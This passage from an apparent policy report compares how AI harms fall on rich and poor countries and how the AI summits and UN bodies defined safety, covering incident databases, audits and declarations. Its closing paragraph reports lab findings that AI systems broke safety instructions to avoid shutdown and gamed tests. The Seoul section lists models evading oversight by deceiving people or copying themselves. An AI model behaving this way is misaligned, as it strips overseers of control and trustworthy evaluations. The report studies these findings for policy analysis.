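The evidence for a distinctly Anglo-American ranking of harms is only modest. African newspapers wrote least about existential risk, and the mostly British newspapers in the European sample wrote more about it than average. But North American newspapers wrote less about it than average, and newspapers everywhere wrote far more about jobs and deception. The priorities of an AI safety institute that tests mainly for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are about as far from the concerns of American newspapers as from those of Nigerian ones. They probably reflect the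 researchers and officials who set up the institute more than the American or British public.

### Jobs and fraud

Whether poorer countries suffer more from AI has to be judged separately for each harm. For example, small models are less safe in African languages than in English, but the claim that the Global South bears most of the burden of data centres is doubtful.

The usual estimates for jobs contradict the critics. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were exposed to generative AI to some degree, compared with 11% in low-income countries. Poorer countries have fewer office jobs and more people working on farms and in markets, where a chatbot can replace less of the work.

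But exposed jobs won't necessarily be lost, and losing a job can hurt far more in a country without unemployment benefits. Suppose one in ten exposed workers everywhere lost their jobs to AI. By the ILO's figures, that would be 3.4% of workers in rich countries and 1.1% in poor ones. If everyone earned the average wage, and benefits replaced 60% of lost wages in rich countries and nothing in poor ones, workers would lose 1.36% of total wages in rich countries and 1.1% in poor ones. The rate of job loss would be about three times as high in rich countries, but the share of income lost would be only slightly higher, and a family with no savings might still suffer more from the smaller loss.

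Rich countries also differ among themselves. The United Nations panel cites a decline of roughly 15% in the relative employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the American gap at 19%. A country's income is therefore a poor guide to how AI will affect its workers. The panel suggests that institutions explain the difference, and notes that economic studies over-represent advanced economies, large firms and formal work. Such studies would miss a translator in Dakar who is paid in cash and gets fewer jobs each month.

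On fraud, the panel states that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to prevent harm and recover from it. It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money, which safeguards designed around other countries' habits might not catch. This is a sensible explanation of why the harm could be unequal, but it doesn't show how unequal the harm is.

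Fraud is hard to measure anywhere. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful and concluded that they did not have enough data to tell. Attackers do not disclose their activity, and people rarely report failed scams. Comparing rich and poor countries would require these missing figures for both, and the number of people scammers targeted in each.

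### Who can check a system

People have little chance of redress if nobody can find out what went wrong. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over a decade. They found no fully published audit of a working system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

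Money for oversight is scarce even where governments spend heavily on AI. Brazil's national plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5% of that (about $21 million at most) is for oversight and governance.

Independent checks can lead to redress. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged a facial recognition system that the law allowed authorities to use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations showed that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links government records on individuals but could not get access to it.

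Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in the result, because they work for Eticas, which carries out audits, and they want development funders to require more audits. They also contrast the small number of southern audits with the 524 firms that sell AI assurance in Britain, but Britain could have many such firms and few published audits of the systems its government uses. A fair comparison would need the share of systems in each region that have been independently checked.

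Even that would not show how many people get a wrong decision overturned, for which the earlier welfare example uses an invented figure. The audit count is good evidence that people outside these governments know little about their systems, but weaker evidence of how much harm the systems do.

### Where incident databases get their cases

Databases of AI incidents list cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. Several are public, and each contains hundreds or thousands of cases. They don't directly show how harm is distributed across regions, because they mostly record what journalists have written. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, as drawn mainly from news and trade media.

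As of May 2024, AIAAIC assigned 424 of its 905 incidents (46.9%) to the United States, 59 to the United Kingdom, 53 to China and 21 to India, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Per person, the United States had more than 80 times as many recorded incidents as India, but AI is unlikely to have been 80 times as dangerous to Americans. AIAAIC also records an incident's country by where it originated, where it mainly had its effects, or both, so an American product that harmed someone in Ghana might appear under the United States.

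The AI Incident Database drew most often on *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*, and four people had submitted about half of its incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some search for cases or use translation software to find them in other languages. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger database of 9,218 incidents, using a language model to sort articles from a news service.

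Researchers who use these databases acknowledge the bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns against treating its figures as global, because its sources are mostly in English and probably under-represent regions that get little coverage. It also notes that its method favours sudden, alarming events over slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, finds a bias towards large AI companies in the English-speaking world.

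New reporting laws will probably widen the gap. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in 2027. The American laws apply to a few frontier developers and do not require publication of the reports. European authorities will receive reports on a wider range of systems, but they do not have to combine or publish them.

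### Why missing data can look like missing harm

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it and record it. The record has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

They imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern. The database has no record of the case, although many people were wrongly refused loans.

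Differences between countries at each filter compound. Suppose AI harms 1,000 people in each of two countries. If 80% of cases pass each of the six filters in the first country, 262 reach the database. If 40% pass each filter in the second, only 4 do. Someone who compared the two totals would conclude that AI was about 65 times as harmful in the first country, even though it harmed the same number of people in both.

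The same arithmetic shows why a gap in the data cannot prove that harm exists. If the second country's filters were as good as the first's, 16 harmed people would also produce about 4 records. The 4 records are therefore consistent with either 1,000 harmed people or 16, and readers cannot tell which from the database alone. A critic who treats every gap as hidden harm could make the same argument about any country and any technology, and no evidence could count against it.

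Other sources can narrow the range, but an estimate of total incidents based on the overlap between the AI Incident Database and the OECD's database would probably be too low. Epidemiologists sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the total number of cases of a disease. If one clinic lists 100 patients, another lists 80 and 40 are on both lists, the first list includes half of the second clinic's patients, so there are probably about 200 patients in total. This method works only if the lists are independent. The two AI databases probably draw on many of the same articles, so they overlap more than independent lists would.

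Company data can reveal cases that the news never reports. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of which must have come from a few entries that described wider patterns. One of these drew on OpenAI's statement about its users. If OpenAI and its competitors broke such figures down by country, researchers could compare Nigeria with the United States without relying on news coverage.

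Audits can do the same for government systems. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a national system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm, using 280 pieces of information about them. The auditors found that the system mostly detected poverty and often scored children from groups missing from its training data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it was never released. Galdon Clavell and Magaard disclosed the findings only in 2026, without naming the country.

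Governments in the Global South could also collect reports themselves. India has no comprehensive AI law, so *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends adding AI incidents to the rules that telecoms companies already follow. This would cover only one industry, but it would include failures that no English-language newspaper had reported. The regulator would also need to record how many people used each system, since 500 incidents among a million users are far more worrying than 500 among a billion.

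## What the AI summits counted as safety, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and the number of countries endorsing the closing text rose from 28 at Bletchley Park to 90 in New Delhi. Critics often assume that a larger group of governments would define AI safety more broadly, and the summits are a rough test of that assumption.

The table shows which harms governments named in each text. The Seoul summit produced two texts because leaders and ministers signed separately. The European Union endorsed all five texts.

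| Text | Countries | African | Latin American and Caribbean | Frontier dangers named | Other harms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | 3 | 2 | Misuse, loss of control, cyber and biological risks | Bias, threats to privacy, deceptive content |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | 0 | 0 | None specifically | Digital divides |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | 3 | 2 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight | Environmental footprint, digital divides |
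| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 7 | 4 | None | Digital divides, market concentration, threats to reliable information |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | 12 | 13 | None | Demand for energy and natural resources |

Summit texts with more signatories did not name more harms. The 90 countries that signed in New Delhi named almost none. None of the five texts mentions surveillance or the people who label data, although both are prominent in the critics' complaints. Governments carry out much of the surveillance, so having more of them sign was unlikely to get it included.

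Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda endorsed texts at all four summits. The texts differ so much that a signature is poor evidence of which harms a government puts first.

### Bletchley Park

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, divided AI's dangers into two groups. It called bias, privacy, human rights and deceptive content "critically important" and welcomed other international bodies' efforts to deal with them. The signatories reserved their own programme for frontier AI, where they feared misuse and loss of control, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and promised shared research, new policies and testing tools for those risks. The declaration did acknowledge everyday harms, contrary to what some critics say, but those critics are largely right that the work that followed ignored them.

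On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies backed a plan for governments to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists no African or Latin American government among the backers, and neither India nor China. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil had helped to agree what the dangers were but had no part in this plan. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

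Delegates from China and the Global South raised wider concerns. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's digital economy minister, called AI a historic opportunity for global development and said it had to be built in a safe, ethical and inclusive way, Condia reported. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of technology, asked for developing countries to have more say and for companies to share AI on open-source terms, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

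Brazil and Chile were the only South American governments at the Bletchley Park summit, and no Central American government attended, according to ESG Investor's *Inclusivity key to minimising AI's social harms*. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records some of the critics' points. Participants said that developing countries might lack the means to build AI and still feel its effects, and warned that biased data could make its harms unequal. They also called for action on present harms as urgently as on frontier risks. The summary does not attribute these points to particular countries.

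Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others also announced £80 million for AI work with African institutions. The money was development aid and gave those institutions no part in testing frontier models.

### The letter about the guest list

Two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested in a letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces much of the letter. The Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated on remote existential risks from systems built by the companies in the room. Their own examples of harm were workers fired by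 an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

These harms are close to those Orembo listed in 2026, but the complaint about the definition of safety did not come only from the Global South. The best-known signatories were unions and rights groups in Europe and North America, along with international federations.

The letter's organisers were right about the guest list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 academic and civil-society bodies, of which one was African (the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights) and one was Latin American (the National University of Córdoba in Argentina). Rise Networks, from Nigeria, also attended but was listed with the companies. Its founder's notes, which Rise Networks published as *Of Guardrails Sandboxes Human Centred Innovation* (2024), try to draw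 lessons from the meeting for Nigeria and the rest of Africa.

Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reports that eleven of the organisations that attended the summit published a second letter criticising it for neglecting discrimination, economic displacement and exploitation. Chinasa Okolo, who attended and later co-wrote the proposal for an African task force with Wiaterek and Abungu, told the magazine that the main conversations had left out the harm AI does to data labellers.

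Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, had argued that the summit would appeal only to a narrow set of countries, while China was already discussing AI governance with developing countries. That criticism did not apply to attendance at New Delhi, but the text from that summit left out data labellers too.

### Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 is the best evidence that a wider group of governments need not neglect catastrophic risk. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement. The ten leaders added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals for the summits, and described the dangers only in general terms. Ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico, described the dangers much more specifically.

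The ministers said a severe risk could come from a model that helped someone outside government obtain chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evaded human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They hoped to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit.

They also agreed with the critics that the context in which people deploy a model can affect how dangerous it is, and that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. The safety institutes later took a step toward such testing by evaluating two models in ten languages.

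China and Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not sign either Seoul text. Their absence weakens the comparison, since Brazil might have asked for a different list. But all the African governments that had signed at Bletchley Park signed again in Seoul, accepting a longer account of frontier dangers.

### Paris

By February 2025 the organisers had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and India co-hosted it. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. A later count in Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* includes 61 countries and the same two organisations.

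The Paris summit's statement comes closest to the critics' lists of harms. Its signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration and make AI environmentally sustainable, and they referred to human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, but did not mention weapons or loss of control. The Paris summit also produced a $400 million public-interest AI initiative and a coalition on AI's environmental effects with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and the governments of Chile, India, Kenya and Morocco.

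Britain and the United States refused to sign, for different reasons. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, report that Britain found the text unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, complained in a speech of "hand-wringing about safety" and wanted the discussion to turn to AI's opportunities.

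The United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign the broadest statement of the critics' concerns. A host that wanted it to sign at the next summit would have to write a different statement.

### New Delhi: the themes and the text

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series to be held in the Global South. The programme, which ran from 16 to 20 February, had three "sutras", or themes (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "chakras", or working groups, on subjects including skills, science, social inclusion and access to computing power. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and attendance estimates range from 300,000 to 600,000, compared with about 150 delegates at Bletchley Park.

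The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is mostly about adoption. The signatories want AI to be affordable, people to learn how to use it, and successful projects to spread between countries. They come closest to naming a harm when they discuss AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources, which they propose to address with more efficient AI. The text does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "rights", "language" or "safety".

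Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summits' declarations and found 15 at Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. They seem to have counted the word "safe" as well, since the Bletchley and Paris figures are correct only if it is included. Word counts are a crude measure of policy, but the complete absence of such references from the New Delhi declaration is unlikely to be accidental.

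The New Delhi summit's working group on safety was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding heading in the summit's declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing and evaluation tools. The declaration has a Trusted AI Commons, apparently the same project renamed. If somebody maintains it, it could help a laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka that cannot afford to develop every test itself.

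The signatories devote a passage to security, calling for a better understanding of AI's "potential security aspects". They also support voluntary, industry-led measures and policies that both enable innovation and promote the public interest. They do not specify whether the security risks include stolen passwords, engineered viruses or models that resist control. Ministers at Seoul had described the last two in some detail, so this was a large step backwards for people worried about catastrophe.

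Few of the people who came to New Delhi could have influenced the declaration's wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened, that is almost identical to the final text. Governments had presumably negotiated over earlier drafts, but the public sessions came too late to change the text. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* records that countries at the summit asked for computing power, data and models, and also raised safety, ethics and human rights. The declaration omitted the last three concerns.

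### How many countries endorsed it

Reports put the number of endorsements at 86, 88, 89, 91 or 92. Most of these figures were correct on a particular date, and the rest of the confusion comes from two organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

| Date in 2026 | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Soon after, with Bangladesh | 87 | 2 | 89 |
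| 24 February, with Costa Rica and Guatemala | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| Latest official list, with Colombia | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The first row comes from the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The second matches the list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The total of 91 comes from the Indian government's announcement in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Some accounts give one of these totals as the number of countries, and others count the two organisations twice.

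The list includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Governments with so little in common can probably agree only on a text that requires very little of them.

The list of endorsing countries is also less representative of the Global South than the total suggests. It includes only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. Nigeria and South Africa had signed in Paris but did not endorse the New Delhi text, and neither did Pakistan. The reasons are unclear, and some countries may be missing because of slow ministries rather than objections to the text.

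### What the companies promised

Critics got a more useful result from companies. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and several Indian firms, signed the two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

Under the first, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated results. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, the purpose is to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change.

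The second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", commits companies to improving how they test their systems across languages and cultures, particularly underrepresented ones. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian signatories.

The second commitment addresses a gap that critics had complained about for years. But a company could say it had strengthened its evaluations whether it added a few tests in Hindi or had doctors check its medical advice in 40 languages. The commitment would be much more useful if companies published their results for each language, including the rate of dangerous answers.

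Figures on use have a similar weakness. They could show that Nigerians often ask a chatbot about malaria, but not how often its answers are wrong. Companies could make the figures more useful by adding what they know about harm in each country.

In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set limits on severe risks and to hold back any model they could not keep within those limits. The New Delhi commitments include no comparable promise, but they do not cancel the Seoul ones. A company that signed both has promised to address weapons risks and to test in more languages, though no government can compel it to do either.

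Commentators sometimes wrongly credit governments with these promises. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* attributes the emphasis on usage data and multilingual models to the declaration, but both come from the companies' commitments. The 90 governments endorsed nothing about languages, so no one can hold them to the commitment on multilingual models. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* is more careful, and says that companies need to do more to carry out the commitments.

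### Why the United States endorsed it

The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as telling the New Delhi summit before the endorsement that the United States "totally" rejects the global governance of AI.

The two positions are easy to reconcile because the declaration requires nothing of any government. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and promises to respect national sovereignty. Brookings suggests that the Trump administration may be open to voluntary cooperation without binding rules or new governing bodies.

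The United States also had a commercial reason to sign, since the declaration favoured wide adoption of AI and the country had the most AI to sell. Kratsios told the delegates that the "gold standard in AI is made in America", and presented American chips, cloud services and models as a way for countries to gain "strategic autonomy". The administration promoted an export programme and a technology branch of the Peace Corps to help countries use these products.

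It is unclear who removed the harms from the New Delhi text, because the available draft dates from only days before the summit. The United States may have had them removed in return for its signature, since it had refused to sign the Paris text, which named several harms. But India also had its own reasons to prefer a text about adoption, including the investment it hoped to attract.

### What critics made of New Delhi

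The Indian government presented the summit as a success for the whole Global South. Vaishnaw said that the company commitments put India at the forefront of "a Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Singh and colleagues, of Carnegie India, largely agree, arguing that spreading AI's benefits is a legitimate basis for global cooperation in its own right and that governments need not deal with safety first. Carnegie India advised one of the summit's working groups, so it had some stake in the outcome.

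Research ICT Africa, where Orembo works, was less impressed in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. It welcomed the wider range of signatories but found the commitments minimal and thought investment had overshadowed any agreement. It also regretted that New Delhi produced no new coalition of governments, whereas Bletchley Park and Seoul had led to safety institutes and Paris to the environmental coalition. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

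The investment figures support this criticism. Companies announced more than $200 billion in investment, but two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them, and Adani's pledge runs until 2035. Spending on data centres in India may benefit that country, but it does not obviously give a hospital in Malawi more computing power.

The money also revives the dispute over resources. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that water use by India's data centres will more than double between 2025 and 2030, and most of the centres are in cities already short of water. Developers in India can build a data centre without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment. In Chile, the assessment gave a court its grounds to stop Google's design in Cerrillos, so residents of Hyderabad or Chennai may have fewer grounds for a legal challenge.

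Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, objected most to the silence about limits and remedies. In *AI Impact Summit* (2026), its delegates describe an exhibition where companies showed military and surveillance systems beside educational chatbots. They complain that the declaration omits human rights and calls for energy efficiency without addressing how data centres affect the people who live near them.

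They do credit the summit with respecting national sovereignty, which leaves countries free to pass stricter laws, and with supporting international processes already under way. The praise for supporting those processes is generous, because the New Delhi text refers only to "existing international and other initiatives", while the Paris signatories had explicitly backed the United Nations' planned scientific panel and dialogue.

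Some critics had expected this. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published by the AI Now Institute a month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) warned that talk of democratising AI could end up meaning more customers for the same few companies. Their example is India's public payments system, which the government built as an open alternative to Big Tech but which Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate. They also note that India exports software platforms to other countries in the Global South, so its interests sometimes differ from theirs.

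By their argument, better language testing can have a drawback. If OpenAI tests its model thoroughly in Yoruba, Yoruba speakers get safer answers, but a Nigerian company with a rival model may lose customers. Critics who worry about harm after deployment should welcome such testing, while those who worry about dependence have reason to hesitate.

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, wrote that the New Delhi summit was open to the public but kept civil society out of the main discussions. It overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The only all-women panel got the last slot on the last day, in a distant room. Alanoca and Okolo saw the summit as a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions.

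Okolo had also complained at Bletchley Park that talk of frontier models left out data labellers. The two complaints are consistent, because a meeting can neglect labellers whether it is discussing biological weapons or investment. Dropping biological weapons from the agenda does not help labellers if all the freed time goes to investment.

Participants at the New Delhi summit still discussed safety. According to Brookings, Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report there, and several groups held sessions on testing and evaluation. The network for a Global South safety agenda also launched in the city that week. But little of this discussion appeared in the summit's declaration.

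The declaration left out both kinds of harm, but the omission probably hurt people worried about welfare algorithms or annotators more. They had more to gain from a strong declaration, because those worried about weapons and loss of control still had the safety institutes.

### Was this what governments had asked for?

India's defenders can reply that critics are judging the summit by their own priorities. Many governments in the Global South fear being excluded from AI more than the technology itself, and the New Delhi summit produced a text about access. Brookings sees the shift from safety to adoption as a response to what much of the world wanted. It would be odd to demand that Southern governments set the agenda and then object when they choose development.

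This is a good answer to the claim that the New Delhi summit ignored the South, but a weaker defence of the declaration, which provides very little access. The signatories "recognize the importance" of affordable AI and "take note" of a voluntary charter on spreading it, which 25 countries and organisations endorsed. They commit no money or computing power.

Few of the governments that complained most memorably about exclusion at the United Nations that September had endorsed the text either. Of the nine in the earlier table of speeches, India and Bangladesh are on the list of endorsers, but Nigeria, Pakistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Africa, Barbados, Türkiye and Argentina are not.

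Governments did not have to choose between access and safety. In Seoul, 27 of them, including India, had signed a single ministerial statement that covered biological weapons, language testing and help for developing countries.

The summits therefore give little support to the assumption that including more governments broadens the definition of safety. The number of governments changed between summits, but so did the host and the US administration. The host's choice of theme and the need for American agreement seem to explain the wording at least as well as the number of Southern signatories. A government that wants welfare errors or annotators' injuries to count as safety issues would have more influence by helping to write the first draft than by signing the final text.

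### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. It has endorsed a text at every summit so far, so its record gives few clues about which definition of safety it prefers.

Singh and colleagues want it to work out what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI would require in practice, since the New Delhi summit left both words undefined. They also want it to start talks on an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently and in local contexts. Developing countries and start-ups could then use tests that only large companies and a few governments can afford today. But the United States would have to drop its objection to new institutions or stay outside this one.

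Alanoca and Okolo are more concerned with who will attend the Geneva summit. They ask the organisers to involve civil society in designing the agenda, choose dates that suit people from different regions, and help those who struggle to get a visa or cannot afford the trip to one of the world's most expensive cities. Geneva also hosts the annual AI for Good summit, and by their account almost half of its speakers in 2025 came from technology companies.

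## What United Nations bodies made of the dispute

Nearly every country keeps diplomats at the United Nations in New York, so a government that cannot afford to attend a summit can still help negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Resolutions are therefore better evidence of what governments everywhere will accept as AI safety than summit declarations are, although none of the Assembly's texts on AI is binding.

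### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, number 78/265, in March 2024, four months after the Bletchley Park summit. The United States led the drafting, and no country asked for a vote. The subject was "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which governments defined much more broadly than a safety institute's programme would suggest. A system had to be reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and privacy, and directed towards sustainable development. Governments listed discrimination and wider digital divides among the risks, referred to accidents and malicious actors only in general terms, and did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

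Orembo's lender that quietly excludes informal workers would not count as safe under this definition. Critics who want a broad meaning of safety have therefore had one since early 2024, with the support of a government that was setting up one of the first safety institutes. The definition changed little in practice, because the institutes chose their own tests and did not have to match them to the resolution.

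China led the drafting of resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted that July, also without a vote. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) summarises it as a call for cooperation on AI capacity-building that takes full account of developing countries' needs, policies and priorities. Governments also asked for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which many readers took as a complaint about US chip export controls.

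The United States and China each backed the other's resolution, and the two overlap a good deal. They differ mainly in that the American text calls for trustworthy systems and help for poorer countries to share in them, while the Chinese text treats the gap in capacity between countries as the problem itself. Both exclude military uses, so neither covers the AI weapons that Abungu and colleagues feared foreign powers would supply to armed groups.

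### A panel for evidence and a dialogue for politics

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on technology in which they promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. The General Assembly took until August 2025 to agree on terms for both. It adopted them by consensus in resolution 79/325, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

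The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can tell governments what the evidence shows but not what to do about it. Governments, companies and campaigners are supposed to discuss what to do at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's organisers sorted the resolution's seven topics into four themes, which the UN lists on the Dialogue's website.

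| Theme | Topics from the resolution |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in capacity; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Developing such systems; making countries' governance approaches compatible |
| Human rights | Protecting rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

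In 2024, governments had defined trustworthy AI to include rights and inclusion, but the organisers assigned those subjects to sessions other than the one on safety. The organisers also put human oversight under rights, although keeping AI under human control is central to the frontier safety agenda. Wrongful refusals of benefits and agents that ignore their instructions would therefore both have fallen outside the safety session.

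### Where the figure of 118 countries comes from

The United Nations panel says 118 countries are absent from the major discussions of AI governance, and it cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, for the figure. UNCTAD took it from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report published in September 2024 by an advisory body that Guterres appointed.

That body looked at seven initiatives outside the UN and counted the countries that belonged to each. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from Bletchley Park and Seoul. Seven countries belonged to all seven, and 118 belonged to none.

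The figure measures membership, mostly of groups that a country cannot join just by choosing to. It is also out of date, because 75 UN members belonged to at least one initiative at the time of the count, and 90 countries have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration. About 15 or more of the 118 must therefore have joined one. The count also excludes the UN's own negotiations, in which all 118 can take part.

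A newer count would not necessarily show more influence, since a country can endorse a text just by signing it. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the Geneva Dialogue that the 118 countries were not "meaningfully" engaged. That is probably closer to the real complaint, but meaningful engagement is much harder to measure.

### Who sits on the panel

Guterres chose 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates (UN, 2026) and put them to the Assembly as a single list. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach. The other 72 members cast no vote. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

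| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% |

The last group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Its share of the seats is two and a half times its share of countries, while the Asia-Pacific group has a quarter of the seats and well over half of the world's people. Between 16 and 20 members come from the Global South, depending on whether one counts China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as part of it. The United States, China and Germany have two members each.

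This is still a far wider group than the one that wrote the International AI Safety Report. Nationality overstates the difference somewhat, because some Southern members work in the North. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, for example, is at Princeton, and Rita Orji of Nigeria is at Dalhousie University in Canada. They may well know more about Dakar or Lagos than their colleagues do, but their laboratories do not add to either city's capacity to test AI.

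### Loss of control and the AI divide in one report

The United Nations panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report gives prominence to the dangers of frontier AI. According to the panel, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results.

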